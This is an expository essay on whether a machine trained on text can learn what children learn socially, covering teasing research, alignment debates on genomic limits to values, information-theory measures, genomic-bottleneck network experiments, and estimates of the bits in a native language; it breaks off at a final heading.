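# Whether a machine can learn what a child learns from other people, and why that learning is hard to measure as information

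## The argument, and what "information" means in it

Children learn much of what they know from other people. Social transmission is the passing of knowledge, skills, norms or values between people by any route other than genes. It includes a child's native language and many things that nobody sets out to teach, such as when teasing is friendly. *Just kidding*, an article on the evolutionary roots of teasing, describes it as a mix of aggression and play that can bring two people closer or permanently harm their relationship, depending on which element predominates. A child who is teased has to judge whether it is friendly from a smile, a tone of voice and what they know of the person.

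Children start learning this early. In an experiment that Colle, Grosse and colleagues (2023) analysed in *Just teasing!*, an adult held out a toy to infants of 9, 12 and 18 months and pulled it away with a smile as they reached for it. In two comparison conditions she fumbled and dropped the toy, or kept it in front of her, so the infants never got it in any condition. By 12 months they looked and reached differently when she was teasing, and by 18 months they smiled more. Learning the rest takes years. For *Being mean, having fun, or getting things done?*, Mills interviewed pupils in the third, sixth and tenth grades. The youngest were adamant that teasing is unfriendly, and called the playful kind joking instead. Sixth-graders thought it could be friendly or unfriendly, and tenth-graders had clearer ideas about when and where it is appropriate. Children get some of their practice with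 brothers and sisters. *“A Pirate Goes Nee-Nor-Nee-Nor!” Humor With Siblings in Middle Childhood* describes the sibling relationship as a "natural laboratory", where a child can try out a joke without putting the relationship at risk.

None of this separates what children learn from what develops through maturation alone. Some of these abilities may also be older than human culture, since *Spontaneous playful teasing in four great ape species* documents similar behaviour in apes.

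### Three claims

One line of argument in alignment theory holds that a machine trained on text would lack what children learn from other people. The argument has no standard version, and people who defend one part of it may well reject another. It consists of three claims. The first is that the genome does not contain what a child learns from others. The second is that no static corpus contains it, where a static corpus is a body of recorded text, speech or video that does not change in response to the learner. The third is that a learner needs particular machinery to take it in.

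In *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, a chatroom conversation with the writer Scott Alexander, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky estimates that the genome's instructions for wiring a brain take up roughly 7.5 megabytes. He says that an adult holds vastly more information than that, which builds up as the brain learns to move muscles, see and read. *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* argues that the genome can wire a detector for cute faces to the cells of the retina, because those cells sit in a predictable place. It probably cannot wire a fear to the concept of death, because that concept forms during life and its location in the brain can't be predicted. What someone learns in a lifetime is not added to their genes, either. Pope (2023) points out in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that in most animal species, everything a generation has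 learned disappears when it dies.

The strong form of the claim about static corpora is harder to find. A news article on Portside reports a weaker claim about one model, trained on recordings of one baby's life. The researchers said the model could not experience the interactions a real baby has, because it had only still images and written text to learn from. Research on teasing suggests the problem may be wider. In *Is teasing meant to be mean or nice?*, Andrews (2024) notes that online teasing lacks the physical and social cues young people use to tell play from harm, so they may misread it more often. But text also contains a lot of discussion of jokes that went wrong, and nobody has shown that this cannot make up for the missing cues. For language, Xu, Ralston and colleagues write in *Wanting to be Understood* that the role of communicative interaction "remains unclear".

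Yudkowsky is also the main source for the claim about machinery. In his earlier essay *Detached Lever Fallacy*, a starship captain pries a control lever off an alien ship and expects it to work on his own. Yudkowsky argues that a loving upbringing is like that lever, because it works only through machinery already in the child. An animal that grows thick fur only in cold weather needs more genetic complexity than one that always grows it, since it also needs a sensor for cold and a connection from the sensor to the fur. Responding to a culture also takes inherited complexity, and a lizard sent to college would learn little because it lacks that complexity.

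In the chatroom conversation, Alexander asks whether a child whose parents punish stealing learns "don't steal" or "don't get caught stealing". As long as the parents catch every theft, the punishments fit both rules equally well, so something else must determine which one the child adopts. Yudkowsky answers that humans inherit a list of parts from which human morality is comparatively easy to build. Alexander offers a simpler explanation, that a five-year-old is bad at not getting caught, settles on "never steal", and never tests the matter again. If Alexander is right, much less special machinery is needed, and a machine might manage with an ordinary learning algorithm and the right early experience.

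Viteri, in *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, goes further in that direction and argues that for a sufficiently capable AI, the training data and procedure matter more than the architecture. The researcher Steven Byrnes replied that most children learn to play with other children because a play drive in their own brains makes them want to. A chess program living with the same family for ten years would spend them on chess. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals* similarly locates the machinery in the child's reward function, the internal process that makes some outcomes pleasant and others unpleasant, and says that parents control only a few of its inputs. The commenter adds that programmers, unlike parents, can write the reward function themselves. So even if the claim about machinery is true, people may still be able to build that machinery.

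It does change what would count as a failure of text. If Yudkowsky is right, even a complete recording of a childhood could fail to give a machine a child's values. In the written debate *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi disputes the starting point, holding that children do most of their learning for themselves. In his example, they arrive at the concept of a chair largely on their own and then attach the word "chair" to it. If so, other people transmit mainly the label, which may be quite little information. That is easier to believe of chairs than of friendly teasing, where other people's reactions are what the child is learning about.

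These claims matter in practice because of alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals agree with human goals. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are trained mostly by predicting text. If people acquire their values through years of exchange with parents, siblings and friends, then a model trained on text may not acquire those values, even if it can describe them fluently. In *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik observes that people are often poor at recognising their own goals, so they cannot simply give a machine a list of them, yet caregivers somehow pass goals and values on to children. She adds that children can revise or reject what they receive, and that each generation needs to do so because its circumstances differ from the last one's. On her account, a machine that only copied its teachers'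 values, however exactly, would still lack this ability.

### Watching people and dealing with them

*Learning from others is good, with others is better* (De Felice, Hamilton and colleagues, 2023), a review of research on human learning, distinguishes three kinds of learning from other people. In observational learning, the learner watches or listens to someone. In imitation, the learner also copies what the other person does. Both can happen in front of a video, because information flows only from teacher to learner. In interactive learning, it flows both ways. The learner nods or frowns, and the teacher slows down or tries another example. The review describes this difference as learning *from* others versus learning *with* them.

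In social interaction, in this sense, each party's behaviour depends on what the other has just done. Its smallest unit is the contingent response, a reaction whose timing and content depend on what the learner has just done. *Playing with Expectations*, an article on how humour develops, describes a simple case in which an infant makes a sound or gesture by accident, an adult laughs, and the infant does it again to get another laugh.

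Interaction seems to help, though the evidence is less uniform than the review's title suggests. In a study of 215 five-year-olds by Kostyrka-Allchorne and colleagues, children with a teacher in the room learned more about unfamiliar shapes than children with the teacher on a screen, whether they handled the shapes or only watched. De Felice and colleagues concede that excitement at the teacher's presence could explain part of that gain. For adults, most comparisons of live and recorded lectures have found no difference in test results. In one of them, Brokfeld and colleagues had 296 medical students take 41 lessons, with a different group watching on video each day, and the exam scores were the same. However, the students could replay the recordings, and studies that held content and time equal found an advantage for live teaching.

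De Felice and colleagues ran their own, tighter test, in which more than 50 adults learned facts about uncommon animals, foods and instruments. They learned some of the facts in a live online session with a teacher and others from a video of another participant's session, in which the teacher was responding to somebody else. The participants remembered more of what they had learned live, and still did a week later. Seeing the teacher's face helped only in the live sessions. But people learned from the videos too, and facts may be easier to learn from a recording than norms or values are. One-way learning can also convey a lot of information. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* describes a young primate's copying of its parents' movements by eye as a high-throughput channel, and recommends estimating its capacity.

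### Measuring information

Saying whether a genome or a corpus "contains" something requires a measure of information. The usual unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a question with two equally likely answers. Picking out one of eight equally likely possibilities takes three such answers, or 3 bits.

Entropy extends this to possibilities that are not equally likely. It is the average number of bits needed to say which of them holds:

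H(X) = Σ p(x) · log₂(1/p(x)).

If an uncle's teasing is friendly three times out of four, the entropy of his intent is 0.75 × 0.415 + 0.25 × 2, or about 0.81 bits. That is less than the 1 bit it would be if friendly and unfriendly teasing were equally likely, because a guess of "friendly" is usually right.

Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another: I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the uncertainty about X, or its entropy, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains after learning Y. Suppose a schoolmate's teasing is hostile as often as it is friendly, and the schoolmate smiles during nine in ten friendly teases and one in ten hostile ones. Before the child looks at the schoolmate's face, the uncertainty about the intent is 1 bit. Afterwards 0.47 bits remain, so the presence or absence of a smile carries 0.53 bits about the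 intent.

The data-processing inequality is the theorem that processing a signal cannot increase the information it carries about its source. If Z depends on X only through Y, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y). Suppose a witness writes down whether the schoolmate smiled, and gets it wrong one time in ten for reasons unconnected with the intent. The note then matches the intent 82 per cent of the time and carries 0.32 bits about it. Someone who has only the note cannot get more information than that about the intent, however long they study it. If the witness writes down only the words, and the schoolmate uses the same words whatever the intent, the note carries no information about the intent.

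These quantities depend on probabilities, so they do not apply to a single object considered alone, as Kolmogorov complexity does. An object's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that outputs it and then halts. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) sets out its main properties. A string that repeats "01" half a million times is a million digits long, but a Python program of 18 characters can print it, which is 144 bits at 8 bits a character. A million coin tosses almost always need a program of about a million bits, because fewer than one such sequence in a thousand can be shortened by even 10 bits. Switching to another programming language changes the complexity by at most a fixed amount, whatever the string. No general procedure can calculate Kolmogorov complexity, so in practice people find upper limits by compressing the object.

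### An upper limit on what culture can put into a mind

With these definitions one can write down the most basic constraint on social transmission. Let C be the culture a child grows up in, G the child's genome, S everything the child senses while growing up, and M the resulting mind. C has to be a variable, one culture out of the many in which the child might have grown up, since otherwise it has no entropy. Culture can reach the mind only through the genome and the senses. If the other influences on the brain, such as chance events in its growth, have nothing to do with culture, the data-processing inequality gives

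I(C;M) ≤ I(C;G,S).

Suppose a child could be born into any of 1,024 equally likely cultures, so that identifying the right one takes 10 bits. Suppose also that the genome contains no information about which culture it is, and that everything the child ever sees and hears narrows the possibilities to four equally likely ones. The senses then provide 8 bits about the culture, so the mind can contain at most 8 bits about it.

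The right-hand side is the sum of two terms. I(C;G) is the information the genome gives about the culture, and I(C;S|G) is the information the senses add once the genome is known. The first term is slightly above zero because families pass down both genes and customs. A person's ancestry is therefore a clue to the language they speak, even though genes don't encode that language.

S must also include the child's own acts as the child perceives them, because what a contingent response reveals can depend on the act that prompted it. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of household. One laughs at teasing about food and frowns at teasing about clothes, and the other does the reverse. A child picks one of the two topics at random and gets a laugh. Neither the laugh nor the topic alone carries any information about which kind of household it is, but together they carry the full 1 bit. A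 recording that captures both also carries that bit, so the inequality doesn't imply that taking part provides more information than watching a complete record. However, the record lacks the response to anything the child would have tried but nobody in it did.

For a machine, the program takes the place of the genome and the training corpus takes the place of the senses. A corpus drawn from millions of writers may well carry more total bits about a culture than one childhood does, so the claim about static corpora has to be about particular content.

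The inequality limits the total number of bits, but it can't show which signals mattered. If a smile and a tone of voice carry the same bit, removing either one leaves the limit unchanged, even though the child may have relied on only one of them. Scientific American's *Are Infants Born Prepared For Learning?* describes a theory called natural pedagogy, in which an adult who shows a child how to open a milk carton also signals, by the way they show it, that the lesson holds for all such cartons. The hypothesis is that the child uses that signal instead of working out the rule from many examples. A total count of bits cannot confirm or refute this.

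The inequality also doesn't account for what a limited learner can extract. Finzi and colleagues point out that Shannon's measures and Kolmogorov complexity assume an observer with unlimited computing power. Such an observer could in principle read an encrypted diary without the key, but the diary is useless to an ordinary reader who lacks it. Conversely, AlphaZero learned chess and Go from the rules and its own games, without human data. By the classical measures it learned next to nothing, yet it plays at a superhuman level. Finzi and colleagues propose a different measure, epiplexity, for the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. A child and a machine may also differ in what they can extract, so a pattern in people's reactions that is obvious to one may be practically undetectable to the other.

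Finally, every bit counts the same. If the chances are even, learning whether a schoolmate means harm provides 1 bit, and so does learning whether the schoolmate's coat is grey or brown. A corpus could contain billions more bits than a childhood and still lack the few from which a child learns how to take a joke.

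## The genome: how much of a person's mind and values it can specify

The human genome is a sequence of about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds and takes 2 bits to specify, so the whole sequence takes 6.2 billion bits, or about 775 megabytes. This is an upper limit on the information in the sequence, since parts of it repeat and could be compressed. A person has two copies, one from each parent, but they are nearly identical, so the second adds little information.

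A full list of the connections in a human brain would be far longer than the genome. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) estimates its length in *A critique of pure learning*. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with more than 1,000 synapses, the connections through which neurons signal to one another, so it has at least 10¹⁴ connections. Saying where one of them leads means picking one neuron out of 10¹¹, which takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits. The full list therefore takes about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. Zador and his colleagues call the gap between the size of the genome and the size of this list the genomic bottleneck.

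Other versions of the count give somewhat different figures, but none comes close to closing the gap between the genome and the brain's wiring. Zador starts from 3 billion base pairs and rounds the result up to 1 gigabyte. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, put the human genome at about 10⁹ bits, roughly a sixth of what 2 bits per base pair would give. For the brain they count only the cortex, with 10¹⁰ neurons, and get 10¹⁵ bits or more. Zador calls the genome at least six orders of magnitude too small, although his own numbers give a factor of about 600,000. Yudkowsky's figure of 7.5 megabytes covers only the instructions for wiring the brain, and it makes the gap a hundred times wider. Zador also counts the order in which each neuron's connections are listed, which makes no difference to the brain, and leaving it out reduces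 his 37 bits per connection to about 28.

The genome of an animal with a very small brain has room to specify every connection in it. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and a table of every possible connection between them takes about 90,000 bits. The worm's genome, at 100 million base pairs, could hold that table two thousand times over. Zador reports that the wiring is largely the same in every worm of an inbred strain, as we would expect if the genome specified each connection. He also notes that the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of the human one. Evolution could evidently have produced a larger human genome, and Zador suggests that the small one may be an advantage because it favours general wiring rules over rules that suit only one situation.

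### A small network that generates a large one

If the genome cannot list the connections, it has to contain rules for making them. Such a rule can be very short. "Connect to your four nearest neighbours" specifies a grid of any size, although a grid does nothing interesting. Shuvaev and colleagues, who include Zador, asked whether a compact set of rules could specify a network that performs well on a task before any training.

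The experiment used two artificial neural networks. The larger, the p-network (for phenotype), performs the task. The smaller, the g-network (for genome), generates the p-network's weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection. Every neuron in the p-network has a binary label. Given the labels of two neurons, the g-network outputs the weight of the connection between them, and repeating this for every pair produces all of the p-network's weights. The labels loosely imitate the molecules on cell surfaces that help growing nerve fibres find their targets.

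Training alternates between the two. The researchers train the p-network on its task for a short while, then train the g-network to reproduce the resulting weights. They replace the p-network's weights with the g-network's approximation and start again. For handwritten digits they went round this loop 500 times. The aim is to make the following sum as small as possible:

J = E₀(G) + γH(G).

G is the artificial genome, E₀(G) is the error the p-network makes before any training of its own, H(G) is the information in the genome, and γ sets how heavily that information counts. In practice the researchers used the number of parameters in the g-network as a stand-in for H(G), fixed that number in advance, and minimised E₀(G).

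| Task | Parameters in the p-network | Compression | Score before training | Score after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs in ten categories (CIFAR-10) | about 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

A network with random weights scores about 10 per cent on either task. When the researchers shuffled the generated weights for the digits, accuracy fell to that level, so the g-network had captured which connection gets which weight, not just the weights' typical size. In the video game BeamRider, performance before training stayed excellent up to about 3,500-fold compression. For HalfCheetah, a simulated running animal, the researchers report only 4.9-fold compression, but the untrained network ran almost as well as a trained one. The untrained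 network also avoided the tumbling and upside-down gliding that networks trained in the usual way often settled on.

Compression did not reliably extract anything more general. After the g-network was trained on digits, the p-network learned pictures of clothing slightly more slowly than one that started from random weights. Transfer from photographs to house numbers did work, and it matched the result of copying all the weights while using 92 times fewer parameters. Compressed networks began at a higher score but improved no faster than others. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that the loop is unlike biology, because what the p-network learns flows back into the genome. Pope pointed out that in nature, what an animal learns is mostly lost when it dies.

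*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi et al., 2026) applies the method to working memory. In one of its two tasks, a network reads a string of ones and zeros and must determine whether the last two digits contain an odd number of ones, then the last three, and so on up to the last N. The network is a chain of copies of one module, and it gains a copy each time the task gets harder. The copies are identical inside, so only the links between them and the final readouts need training. With 80 neurons in a module, each link has 6,400 weights, so training the links directly adds parameters with every new module. Instead, a g-network with three layers of 16 neurons generates all the links, and its size stays almost constant as the chain grows.

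In the robustness tests, both kinds of network had learned to handle up to 40 digits. When modules had fewer than 60 neurons, the generated links withstood random disturbances better. They were also much simpler. Adding up 3 to 7 basic patterns reproduced a generated link with 90 per cent fidelity, while a random link between modules of 80 neurons would need about 40 patterns. As in the earlier experiments, the researchers trained the networks with backpropagation, the standard algorithm for neural networks, rather than anything like natural selection. Some g-networks were slow to start learning, depending on their random starting weights.

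All these ratios are well below the 600,000-fold compression that a genome would need to specify Zador's whole list. Shuvaev and colleagues calculate that the smallest workable g-network grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, which would allow far higher ratios in larger networks, but they have not built one on that scale. Some of the compression may reflect redundancy in the original networks, since researchers can often delete 90 per cent of a network's weights with little loss of accuracy.

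Digits are a human invention that children learn from other people, yet 1,973 parameters are enough to recognise them 94 per cent of the time. At 32 bits each, those parameters take up about 8 kilobytes, and the human genome has room for nearly 100,000 such sets. If the genome contains no knowledge of digits, Zador's account of when animals benefit from learning explains this better than a lack of space does. A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the fruit grows, because that differs from one place and one lifetime to the next. Numerals and customs also change too quickly for natural selection to build them into the genome.

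### From "too small" to "learned from other people"

Researchers have drawn almost opposite conclusions from the genome's limited capacity about how much must be learned. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) predicts that animals under tighter genomic constraints should depend more on experience after birth, since learning has to compensate for what the genome leaves out. Zador concludes that most animal behaviour is innate and that the genome encodes it in compressed form. He points out that spiders can hunt as soon as they are born and colts walk within hours, which leaves very little time for learning. *Complex computation from developmental priors*, a study by Barabási and colleagues, adds the example of newly hatched turtles heading for the sea.

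Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a thing, shows what the size of the genome does and doesn't imply:

K(brain) ≤ K(genome) + K(experience) + K(noise) + c.

Noise here means the chance events during growth. The constant c is the length of a program that simulates development. The simulator computes the finished brain from the genome, everything that happened to the body, and the outcome of every chance event. If each program marks its own end, the simulator and the shortest programs for its three inputs can be joined into one program that outputs the brain. The shortest program for the brain cannot be longer than this combined program.

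Nobody knows the brain's complexity. If it were close to 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, experience and noise would have to supply nearly all of it, unless the simulator were itself enormous. But Zador's number is the length of an explicit list, which can be far longer than the shortest description of what it lists. Listing a grid of 10¹¹ neurons, for example, would take more than 10¹³ bits, but one sentence can describe it. Zador's own example is the instruction to find the network that plays Go as well as possible. That instruction and the rules of the game fit on a page, although carrying it out takes a huge amount of computation.

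Noise could also account for a large part of any excess. Shuvaev and colleagues mention a possible wiring rule under which each neuron connects, on average, to 10 per cent of its nearby neighbours. If each neuron has 10,000 such neighbours, it makes about 1,000 connections, the number Zador assumes. Each possible connection has a probability of 0.1 and therefore an entropy of 0.47 bits, which gives 4,700 bits per neuron and 4.7 × 10¹⁴ bits for the brain. A rule of a dozen words would produce about an eighth of Zador's total, and none of that information would be knowledge. Mitchell and Cheney argue in *The Genomic Code* (2024) that development does involve chance. They compare the genome to a generative model, a program that stores a compressed description of its training data and uses it to produce new examples, partly at random. The same genome can therefore produce a different individual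 each time.

Much of the information a child gets from experience does not come from other people. Suppose a child heard three words in every waking second until the age of 18, and each word carried 20 bits. At 16 waking hours a day, that makes about 23 billion bits, less than a hundred-thousandth of Zador's total. Seeing faces and gestures would add more information, but so would seeing walls, trees and falling cups. Zador describes how rat pups form a map of space in the brain when they first explore outside the nest. The tendency to form such a map is innate, but the pups learn its content from the place itself, without other rats having to teach them.

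The surroundings can even take over work that genes could have done. Kaznatcheev and Kording (2022), in *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution*, call this developmental compression. A process that once relied on a signal encoded in the genome comes to rely on one from another part of the body or from outside, and the genome can then be shorter. They illustrate the flexibility this requires with blood vessels, which grow in response to cells that lack oxygen, so the genome doesn't have to specify each vessel's position. If brains develop in a similar way, some of the information the genome leaves out is the same for every child who grows up with light, gravity and solid objects.

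A better test of what the genome contains is to change the upbringing and keep the genes. Biologists have done this with deer mice, as Zador reports. Closely related species dig very different burrows, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. A human child, by contrast, learns the language of the household that raises it, whatever its biological parents spoke. A genome a thousand times larger would not change this. Many abilities are partly inherited and partly learned. Infants can tell faces apart soon after birth, but they have to learn which face belongs to whom.

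### Whether genes can attach a value to a learned concept

A value such as "death is bad" would take up very little space in the genome. The harder problem is connecting it to the right thing in the brain. The AI alignment researcher Alex Turner made this argument in 2022, in the essay discussed earlier on cute faces and the fear of death.

Turner considers a programmer who wants an AI to value trees. The AI will form a concept of a tree during training, but nobody can say beforehand which of its circuits will encode the concept. The programmer therefore cannot write code in advance that finds the concept and counts the trees the AI believes there are. Evolution faced the same difficulty, because the genome has to specify its circuits before the brain has learned anything. Turner thinks the genome cannot wire detectors for various thoughts, including those about seeking power, cheating on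 a partner, one's own family and people of higher status. He infers that the genome hardcodes only relatively simple things, such as the brain's overall architecture and its systems for learning and reward, and that complicated values grow out of these.

Turner doubts that the concept of a person forms in roughly the same place in everyone, as the brain's edge detectors do. People who are blind from birth develop very different functional areas in their brains, so a circuit that checked the usual place would find the wrong thing. If caring about others depended on that circuit, people born blind would lack an important part of that care. Turner first put the chance that evolution had found some other workaround below 4 per cent. He raised the estimate to about 8 per cent after a conversation with the researcher Richard Ngo, and later lowered it to 3 per cent because of arguments from the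 1950s about whether animal behaviour is innate.

Turner presents three possibilities: evolution solved the problem in a way that AI developers could copy, it solved the problem in a way they cannot copy, or it never solved the problem and human values arise by some other route. He argues for the third. He adds that either the first or the third would be enormous news for alignment.

Imprinting suggests how evolution might have shaped what animals value without specifying it fully in the genome. A newly hatched gosling follows the first large moving thing it sees, which is usually its mother. A commenter on Turner's essay argued that evolution uses this method widely. On this view, a crude innate detector only has to pick out the right learned circuit early on, when few other circuits match the detector, and the learned circuit then takes over. Another commenter pointed out that animals regulated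 hunger and other needs long before they had large brains, so evolution could attach new learning to signals that already existed. On either account, the genome provides a rough pointer, and what it points to depends on the surroundings, so a gosling that hatches in front of a person may follow the person.

This would make social interaction important even where a motivation is innate. It would also limit what anyone can conclude from Turner's argument, which rules out a ready-made connection between a gene and the concept of death but leaves many indirect ones possible.

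### Miller's reply and what heritability measures

In *The heritability of human values*, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller criticised Turner's argument. His target was shard theory, which Turner developed with Pope. According to this theory, a person's values are many learned tendencies, each active in certain situations, that grow out of simple innate rewards. Miller considers this too close to the old idea that the mind starts as a blank slate. He cites findings from behaviour genetics that values are heritable, that the heritability of behavioural traits tends to rise with age, and that genes influence all areas of the brain. He argues that if upbringing took over from a few innate rewards after birth, heritability should fall as people grow up.

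Miller also objects that Turner's reasoning would imply that the genome can't build a spine or a retina. The genome has no access to the finished structure in either case, yet it reliably builds both. Genetic variants produce slightly different bodies, and the variants whose bodies work better spread through the population. The same process could produce a fear of death without any gene needing access to the concept of death.

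Turner replied that he accepts all of this as an account of evolution. Natural selection did make people tend to be afraid in situations where death is likely. He denies only that the genome can specify a circuit that fires when, and only when, a person is thinking about death. Another commenter made the same distinction, noting that babies are born with a blink reflex but not with a fear of death in the abstract or a desire for dollar bills, so the real question is how those develop. Miller answered that the path from genes to any complex trait, even a finger, is too intricate for people to follow, and that failing to imagine a path is no evidence against it. He is right, but the question remains open because Turner's conclusion depends on there being no easier path, and Miller doesn't describe one.

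Later in the same discussion, Miller noted that the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby had pointed out in the 1980s that genes can rely on any regularity in the environment that every generation will meet. A child's genome need not specify everything about space, time and causality, because the child is certain to encounter objects that obey them. Similarly, lungs develop properly only in an atmosphere with the right gases, and Miller thinks it would be peculiar to say that they learn their structure from the air. These regularities can also be social. If every child in every generation has had caregivers who respond to it, the genome may rely on those responses as it relies on oxygen. The child would then need them to develop normally, but would not learn from them anything that differs between cultures.

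As for heritability, it is the share of the variation in a trait, within a particular population, that genetic differences account for:

h² = Var(genetic) / Var(total).

Suppose people's scores on a questionnaire about some value have a variance of 8, with 4 coming from genetic differences and 4 from differences in upbringing. The heritability is 4/8, or 0.5. If every family then adopts the same upbringing, the contribution from upbringing falls to zero and the heritability rises to 1, even though children learn as much from their parents as before. Heritability can also be low for a trait that genes specify. Genes specify that people have five fingers on each hand, but most of the variation in how many fingers adults have comes from accidents.

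Under simple assumptions, one can convert heritability into bits. If genetic and environmental influences are independent, add up, and each follow a normal distribution, a person's genes provide ½ log₂(1/(1 − h²)) bits about their score, where h² is the heritability. For a heritability of 0.5, that is half a bit. Unlike the quantities above, this is information about where the person stands relative to others, and it would be the same whether the value itself took ten bits to describe or ten million.

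Most such studies also compare people within a single culture. A commenter on Miller's essay observed that culture shifts the average, whereas these studies explain only differences around the average. The culture C therefore has no entropy within the sample, so the studies cannot measure how much of it reaches the mind. They do count against the narrower belief that differences between families explain most of the differences between people's values. Miller reports that shared family environment accounts for much less than many people expect. Friends, schools and everything that all families in a society share could still shape those values.

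Shard theory is also compatible with high heritability. One of its two authors guessed that genes account for about half of the variation in a typical trait, including values, and said that the theory concerns only the mechanism. Byrnes suggested that heritability rises with age because people gradually find the ideas and surroundings that suit their innate rewards. Another commenter on *The heritability of human values* agreed that human values are largely genetic but objected that heritability could not support Miller's claims. Miller asked what measure would be better, and the commenter could not immediately offer one.

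The genome's small size is encouraging for anyone who wants to give a machine the inherited part of a child's ability to learn from other people. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) argue in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* that evolution shaped the brain to constrain human behaviour so that people could learn from society and take part in it. Whatever those constraints are, their genetic description fits into 775 megabytes along with the instructions for the rest of the body, though it needs a cell to read it. Byrnes guesses that the innate reward circuitry alone would take a few thousand lines of pseudocode. But a short description can be very hard to find. By Zador's account, evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find the brain's wiring rules, testing them on countless quadrillions of animals.

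## Counting the bits in a native language

A native language is a good place to start counting what children learn from other people, because almost every child learns one and linguists can describe much of what a speaker knows. In *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, Mollica and Piantadosi (2019) estimated how much an English speaker has learned about the language by the age of 18. Their best guess is about 12.5 million bits. The human genome could hold nearly 500 times that much information.

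Mollica and Piantadosi keep the estimate rough because they aim only to get the order of magnitude right. They follow the example of the physicist Enrico Fermi, who dropped scraps of paper during an atomic bomb test and judged the strength of the explosion from how far the blast moved them. He estimated 10,000 tons of TNT, and the true figure was 18,000.

For each kind of knowledge, they take the learner's uncertainty before learning and subtract the uncertainty that remains afterwards:

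ΔH = H(R) − H(R|D).

R is what the child has to find out (such as the meaning of a word), D is everything the child has observed, and H is entropy. The calculation requires a list of the alternatives and a description of what an adult knows, but not a theory of how children learn.

| Kind of knowledge | Lower bound (bits) | Best guess (bits) | Upper bound (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phonemes | 375 | 750 | 1,500 |
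| Word forms | 200,000 | 400,000 | 640,000 |
| Word meanings | 553,809 | 12,000,000 | 40,000,000 |
| Word frequency | 40,000 | 80,000 | 120,000 |
| Syntax | 134 | 697 | 1,394 |
| Total | 794,318 | 12,481,447 | 40,762,894 |
| Total per day over 18 years | 121 | 1,900 | 6,204 |

Phonemes are the sounds that distinguish one word from another, like the first sounds of "pat" and "bat". Mollica and Piantadosi compared the range of sounds people can hear with the much narrower range a speaker associates with each phoneme. This gave about 15 bits for each of 50 phonemes. For word forms, they measured how predictable the sounds in a word are. Specifying an average word takes 43 bits using only how common each sound is, and 16 bits using the three preceding sounds as well. They guessed that the figure would continue to fall, so they used 10 bits per word and multiplied by an assumed vocabulary of 40,000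 words and idioms.

For word frequency, the researchers asked 251 people which of two words was more common, and the answers were right 76.6 per cent of the time. The researchers concluded that people sort words into about four levels of frequency, which takes 2 bits per word. But this assumes that people always choose wrongly when both words are on the same level. If people guess and are right half the time, the same score implies about two levels and 1 bit per word, which is the lower bound in the table.

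### Deriving the figures for syntax and word meanings

Syntax is the way words combine into sentences. Mollica and Piantadosi measure knowledge of it by how many ways a listener could group the words of a sentence into nested pairs. Three words allow two groupings. "Bill met John" groups the last two words together, and "Jill's sister cried" groups the first two, so knowing the right grouping is worth 1 bit. For a sentence of *l* words, the number of groupings is the Catalan number C with index *l* − 1, where

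Cₙ = (2n)! / (n! (n + 1)!).

The words of an 11-word sentence can be grouped in 16,796 ways, and picking the right one takes about 14 bits. "Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition" adds up the bits for 111 example sentences from a linguistics textbook, chosen to cover the main phenomena of English, and gets 697 bits. Adding them up is valid only if the sentences have almost no structure in common. For its lower bound, the paper halves the length of every sentence, and for its upper bound, it assumes linguists could find twice as many independent sentences.

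The figure of 697 bits may be too low. The preprint, *Humans store ∼ 1.5 megabytes during language acquisition*, gives 9.7 bits for the 11-word sentence. That is the natural logarithm of 16,796, but bits require the base-2 logarithm. The published version corrects this example to 14 bits but keeps the same total. If the total was also calculated with natural logarithms, it should be about 1,000 bits. The method also counts only how words are grouped, and omits information such as which words are nouns and which are verbs.

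For word meanings, they imagine a space with hundreds of dimensions in which similar meanings lie close together. A child who has just heard the word "accordion" for the first time could place it anywhere in the space. Someone who knows the word has narrowed it down to a small region, though they may be unsure whether it includes concertinas. If R is the spread of the whole space, r the spread of one word's meaning and N the number of dimensions, the formula is

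bits per word = (N/2) · log₂(R/r).

To estimate R and r, they took 10,000 random nouns from WordNet, a database that links words by meaning, and compared each noun's distance to far-away words with its distance to close neighbours. This gave between 0.5 and 2 bits per dimension, and they chose 1. They chose 300 dimensions, within the range of 100 to 500 used in earlier research. At 300 bits per word, 40,000 words take 12 million bits.

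The formula appears to contain a mistake. If R and r are standard deviations, as the paper states, each doubling of R/r should add a full bit per dimension, but the formula adds only half a bit. The paper sets R at four times r, so each dimension should count for 2 bits, and the best guess for word meanings should be 24 million bits. The difference matters little for an estimate that aims only at the right order of magnitude, and 24 million is still below the paper's upper bound.

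Their lower bound for word meanings assumes that a child is born with all 40,000 concepts and only has to learn which word goes with which concept. There are 40,000 possibilities for the first word, 39,999 for the second, and so on, which makes 40,000! possible pairings. The base-2 logarithm of that number is 553,809 bits, or about 14 bits per word.

### How far to trust the total

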